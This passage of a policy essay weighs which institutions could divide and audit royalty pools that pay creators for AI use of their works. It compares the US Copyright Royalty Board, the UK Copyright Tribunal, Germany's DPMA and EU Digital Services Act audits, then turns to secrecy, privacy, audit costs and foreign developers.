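Private contracts can separate the powers well for the companies that sign them. A record label, for example, can insist on an outside auditor and an arbitrator. But its artists aren't parties to the agreement, so they depend on the label to use those rights and have to take complaints about their own payments to the label.

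Contributors' organisations are strongest at setting and changing the rule, because the people affected by the result can vote on it. Under German law, people whose rights a society manages but who aren't members also elect delegates at least every four years, and those delegates can vote on the distribution plan. The organisations are weaker at checking the developer's side of the calculation, because the members' auditor can examine it only if the licence or a law allows it.

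A public fund can formally separate all five powers, and a legislature can give the auditor access that no songwriter could negotiate. But a public fund can also give one agency too much power. The American repayment dispute arose in a public system, where payees faced staff calculations and a judges' order that they couldn't see.

The best arrangement would combine parts of the different positions. The legislature would set the duty to pay and any share reserved for makers. Contributors would vote on the formula within their own field, since poets and novelists know more about the value of poems and novels than legislators do. Societies would calculate the payments from the developer's data, and a technical auditor chosen by a regulator would check both the societies and the developer. A tribunal would hear appeals and could order a recalculation but not write new principles. Large rightsholders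 could still negotiate their own contracts, but would have the same duty to send makers a statement they can check.

This arrangement would involve at least four institutions, and every handover between them could cause delay. For a pool with a crude formula, such as an equal payment for each title, a society, an accountant and a small-claims procedure would be enough.

### Existing bodies that could serve

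The Copyright Royalty Board does the job closest to dividing an AI pool. Its judges first divide cable royalties between categories, such as films, sport and music, and then among the owners within each category. They divided the royalties for 2010 to 2013 among six groups of claimants. A similar body could divide AI revenue between news, books, music and images. The law in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Proceedings by Copyright Royalty Judges* lets the judges order a final or partial distribution when claimants disagree, and authorise payment straight away when nobody disputes it.

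Courts limit how freely the judges can decide. Justia's *Settling Devotional Claimants v. CRB* (2015) summarises a case about royalties for religious programmes. The judges had rejected both sides' methods of valuing the programmes and, the claimants complained, split the difference. The appeal court agreed that this was arbitrary and unsupported by the evidence. A tribunal for AI would face the same difficulty if it found both a developer's and a publisher's attribution methods unconvincing, so the law should give it a default formula.

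The American procedure is also slow and somewhat daunting. The division of the 2004 royalties among owners began only in August 2013. Claims of up to $1,000 are free to file and larger ones cost $150, but anyone other than an individual needs a lawyer. A separate rule in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Verification of Statements of Account Submitted by Cable Operators and Satellite Carriers* (2014) lets copyright owners audit what the operators report and owe. An AI pool needs a similar separation between the judges who divide the money and the owners' auditors who check the payments into it.

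The UK Copyright Tribunal would be more useful for setting the size of the pool than for dividing it. It mainly settles disputes over licence terms between collecting societies and the businesses that use their members' works, according to its deputy chairman (Keck, 2021, *The Copyright Tribunal*). It asks what a willing seller and a willing buyer would agree, looks at comparable licences, and can backdate its decision and add interest. A case worth up to £50,000 can go through a simplified procedure, usually without a hearing. Legally trained chairs sit with lay members, who in 2021 included a research physicist.

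Several of the tribunal's limits would matter for AI. Normally only customers can start a case, so a developer could challenge a society's price, but the society couldn't bring a case against a developer. The tribunal can't investigate on its own initiative or make an owner or a society offer a licence. It also can't hear a member's complaint against a society, so a British songwriter who doubted an AI payment would have to go elsewhere.

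The British government can itself fine a society or impose a code of practice on it if the society hasn't adopted a proper one. The guidance *Appeal against a copyright licensing fine or code of practice* explains that an appeal suspends the fine but leaves the code in force until a separate tribunal has considered the appeal. The same approach could settle which allocation rule applies during an appeal.

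Germany's patent office, the DPMA, supervises the country's collecting societies. According to its *Supervision under the Act on Collective Management Organisations*, it oversees 14 of them, with a combined revenue of about €2.05 billion in 2024. It checks that their distribution plans aren't arbitrary, and it can demand information and attend their board meetings. Anyone can report a violation. The office can take all measures necessary to make a society meet its legal duties. A fine can't exceed €100,000, about 40 minutes of revenue for GEMA, the music society, but the office can also set a deadline for dismissing an unreliable manager and close a society that keeps breaking the law after a warning.

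The office acts only in the public interest, so a songwriter can't use it to collect a personal debt. It tests whether a distribution plan is arbitrary, so a formula that is unfair to poets can still pass. It supervises societies, not AI developers. But the German act lets societies require a customer to supply the information they need to distribute the money, unless this would take disproportionate effort. A developer might refuse on that ground to trace every output, but would find it harder to refuse to list the licensed works in its training data.

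German law also lets a customer who disputes a price get the licence by paying the amount it accepts and either depositing the rest or paying it conditionally. If a collecting society asks a developer for €1 million and the developer thinks €600,000 is fair, it can pay €600,000 and deposit the other €400,000. Creators don't have to wait for the undisputed €600,000, and the developer can't profit from delay.

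None of these bodies specialises in examining large AI models. The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to the audit that AI payments need, although it doesn't cover those payments. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, these services must pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditor the necessary data and access to their premises. If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, the company has a month to explain how it will respond to the recommendations. Article 40 lets regulators demand the data they need to monitor compliance, and gives approved researchers access to data for studying serious risks to society. The European Commission can fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover.

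Under this act, the company chooses and pays its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please the company. For AI payments, it would be better if developers paid a charge and a regulator chose the auditor.

PEReN, a French government unit of data scientists and other technical staff, could supply the expertise. It helps ministries and regulators examine digital platforms, and the ministries responsible for the economy, culture and digital affairs share authority over it. PEReN advises and tests, while the authority that asked for its help makes any decisions. A body like CNM, which has legal tasks but few engineers, could ask such a service to recompute a sample or examine a log, but it would still need a regulator or a court to order a correction.

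### Secrecy, cost and developers abroad

Developers will object that an audit exposes trade secrets, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that developers may not want to reveal all the details of how they train a model. Most payees need only the rule, the totals and their own figures, while an auditor under a duty of confidentiality can look at the model and the filters. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a company that fears for its trade secrets can ask for a change to a researcher's data request, but it must, rightly, propose another way to supply what the researcher needs.

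Secrecy can also hurt the developer. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, both creators and the platform lose if creators' beliefs about the accuracy of the scores differ from the platform's measurements. Creators can't correct those beliefs if the platform uses a proprietary method they can't reproduce. A method that outsiders can check could therefore make it easier to agree on a contract, though a developer might still prefer secrecy if an audit was likely to increase what it owes.

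Privacy is a better reason for caution, because people put medical questions, business plans and family matters into AI systems. An auditor who recomputes a credit needs the output and the model version, and for some methods the prompt, but not the user's name or account. The developer can remove these and let the auditor work on the developer's premises without taking copies. Automatic removal will miss some personal details, so for sensitive services it may be better to test the model with a fixed set of specially written prompts. These won't show what users asked for, but they are adequate for an annual division between broad kinds of data.

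The public register needs to name works and their owners, but payees' bank details and total income can stay private.

Audits take a larger share of small pools. A $200,000 audit takes 2 percent of a $10 million pool but 20 percent of a $1 million pool. Several small pools could share an auditor, or a regulator could pick a few pools to audit at random each year, so that developers couldn't predict when they would be audited. The cheapest solution is a simpler rule, such as a fixed amount per registered work, which an accountant can check without examining the model. Contributors are better off with a simple rule unless a more elaborate one adds enough accuracy to justify its extra audit cost.

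Developers based abroad are harder to reach. Karapapa (2019), in *Copyright case*, reports a 2018 High Court ruling that the UK Copyright Tribunal can't set the terms of licences for foreign copyrights. In some circumstances it can make an order for the whole of a licence that covers both British and foreign works. Keck gives the example of one set of activities carried out in several countries under one licence and one fee, and adds that the practical limits are very unclear and need new legislation. An AI licence would often raise this question, because a developer may train in one country on works from many others.

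Attaching the duty to sales, as Open Future proposes, avoids part of the problem, and the same law could require the seller to open its log to an auditor. If a developer refused, the regulator could estimate its bill from public revenue figures, as tax authorities do when a business doesn't file its accounts. A developer that thought the estimate too high could produce its records.

A small country has less leverage. A developer that earns €5 million a year there might leave the market rather than admit the country's auditors. Countries could strengthen their position by accepting one another's audits, which would also spare the developer a separate audit in each country. Supervisors of collecting societies in the EU already cooperate to some extent. The German patent office can ask its counterpart in another member state to act against a society based there, and it must give a reasoned answer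 within three months when a counterpart sends it such a request.
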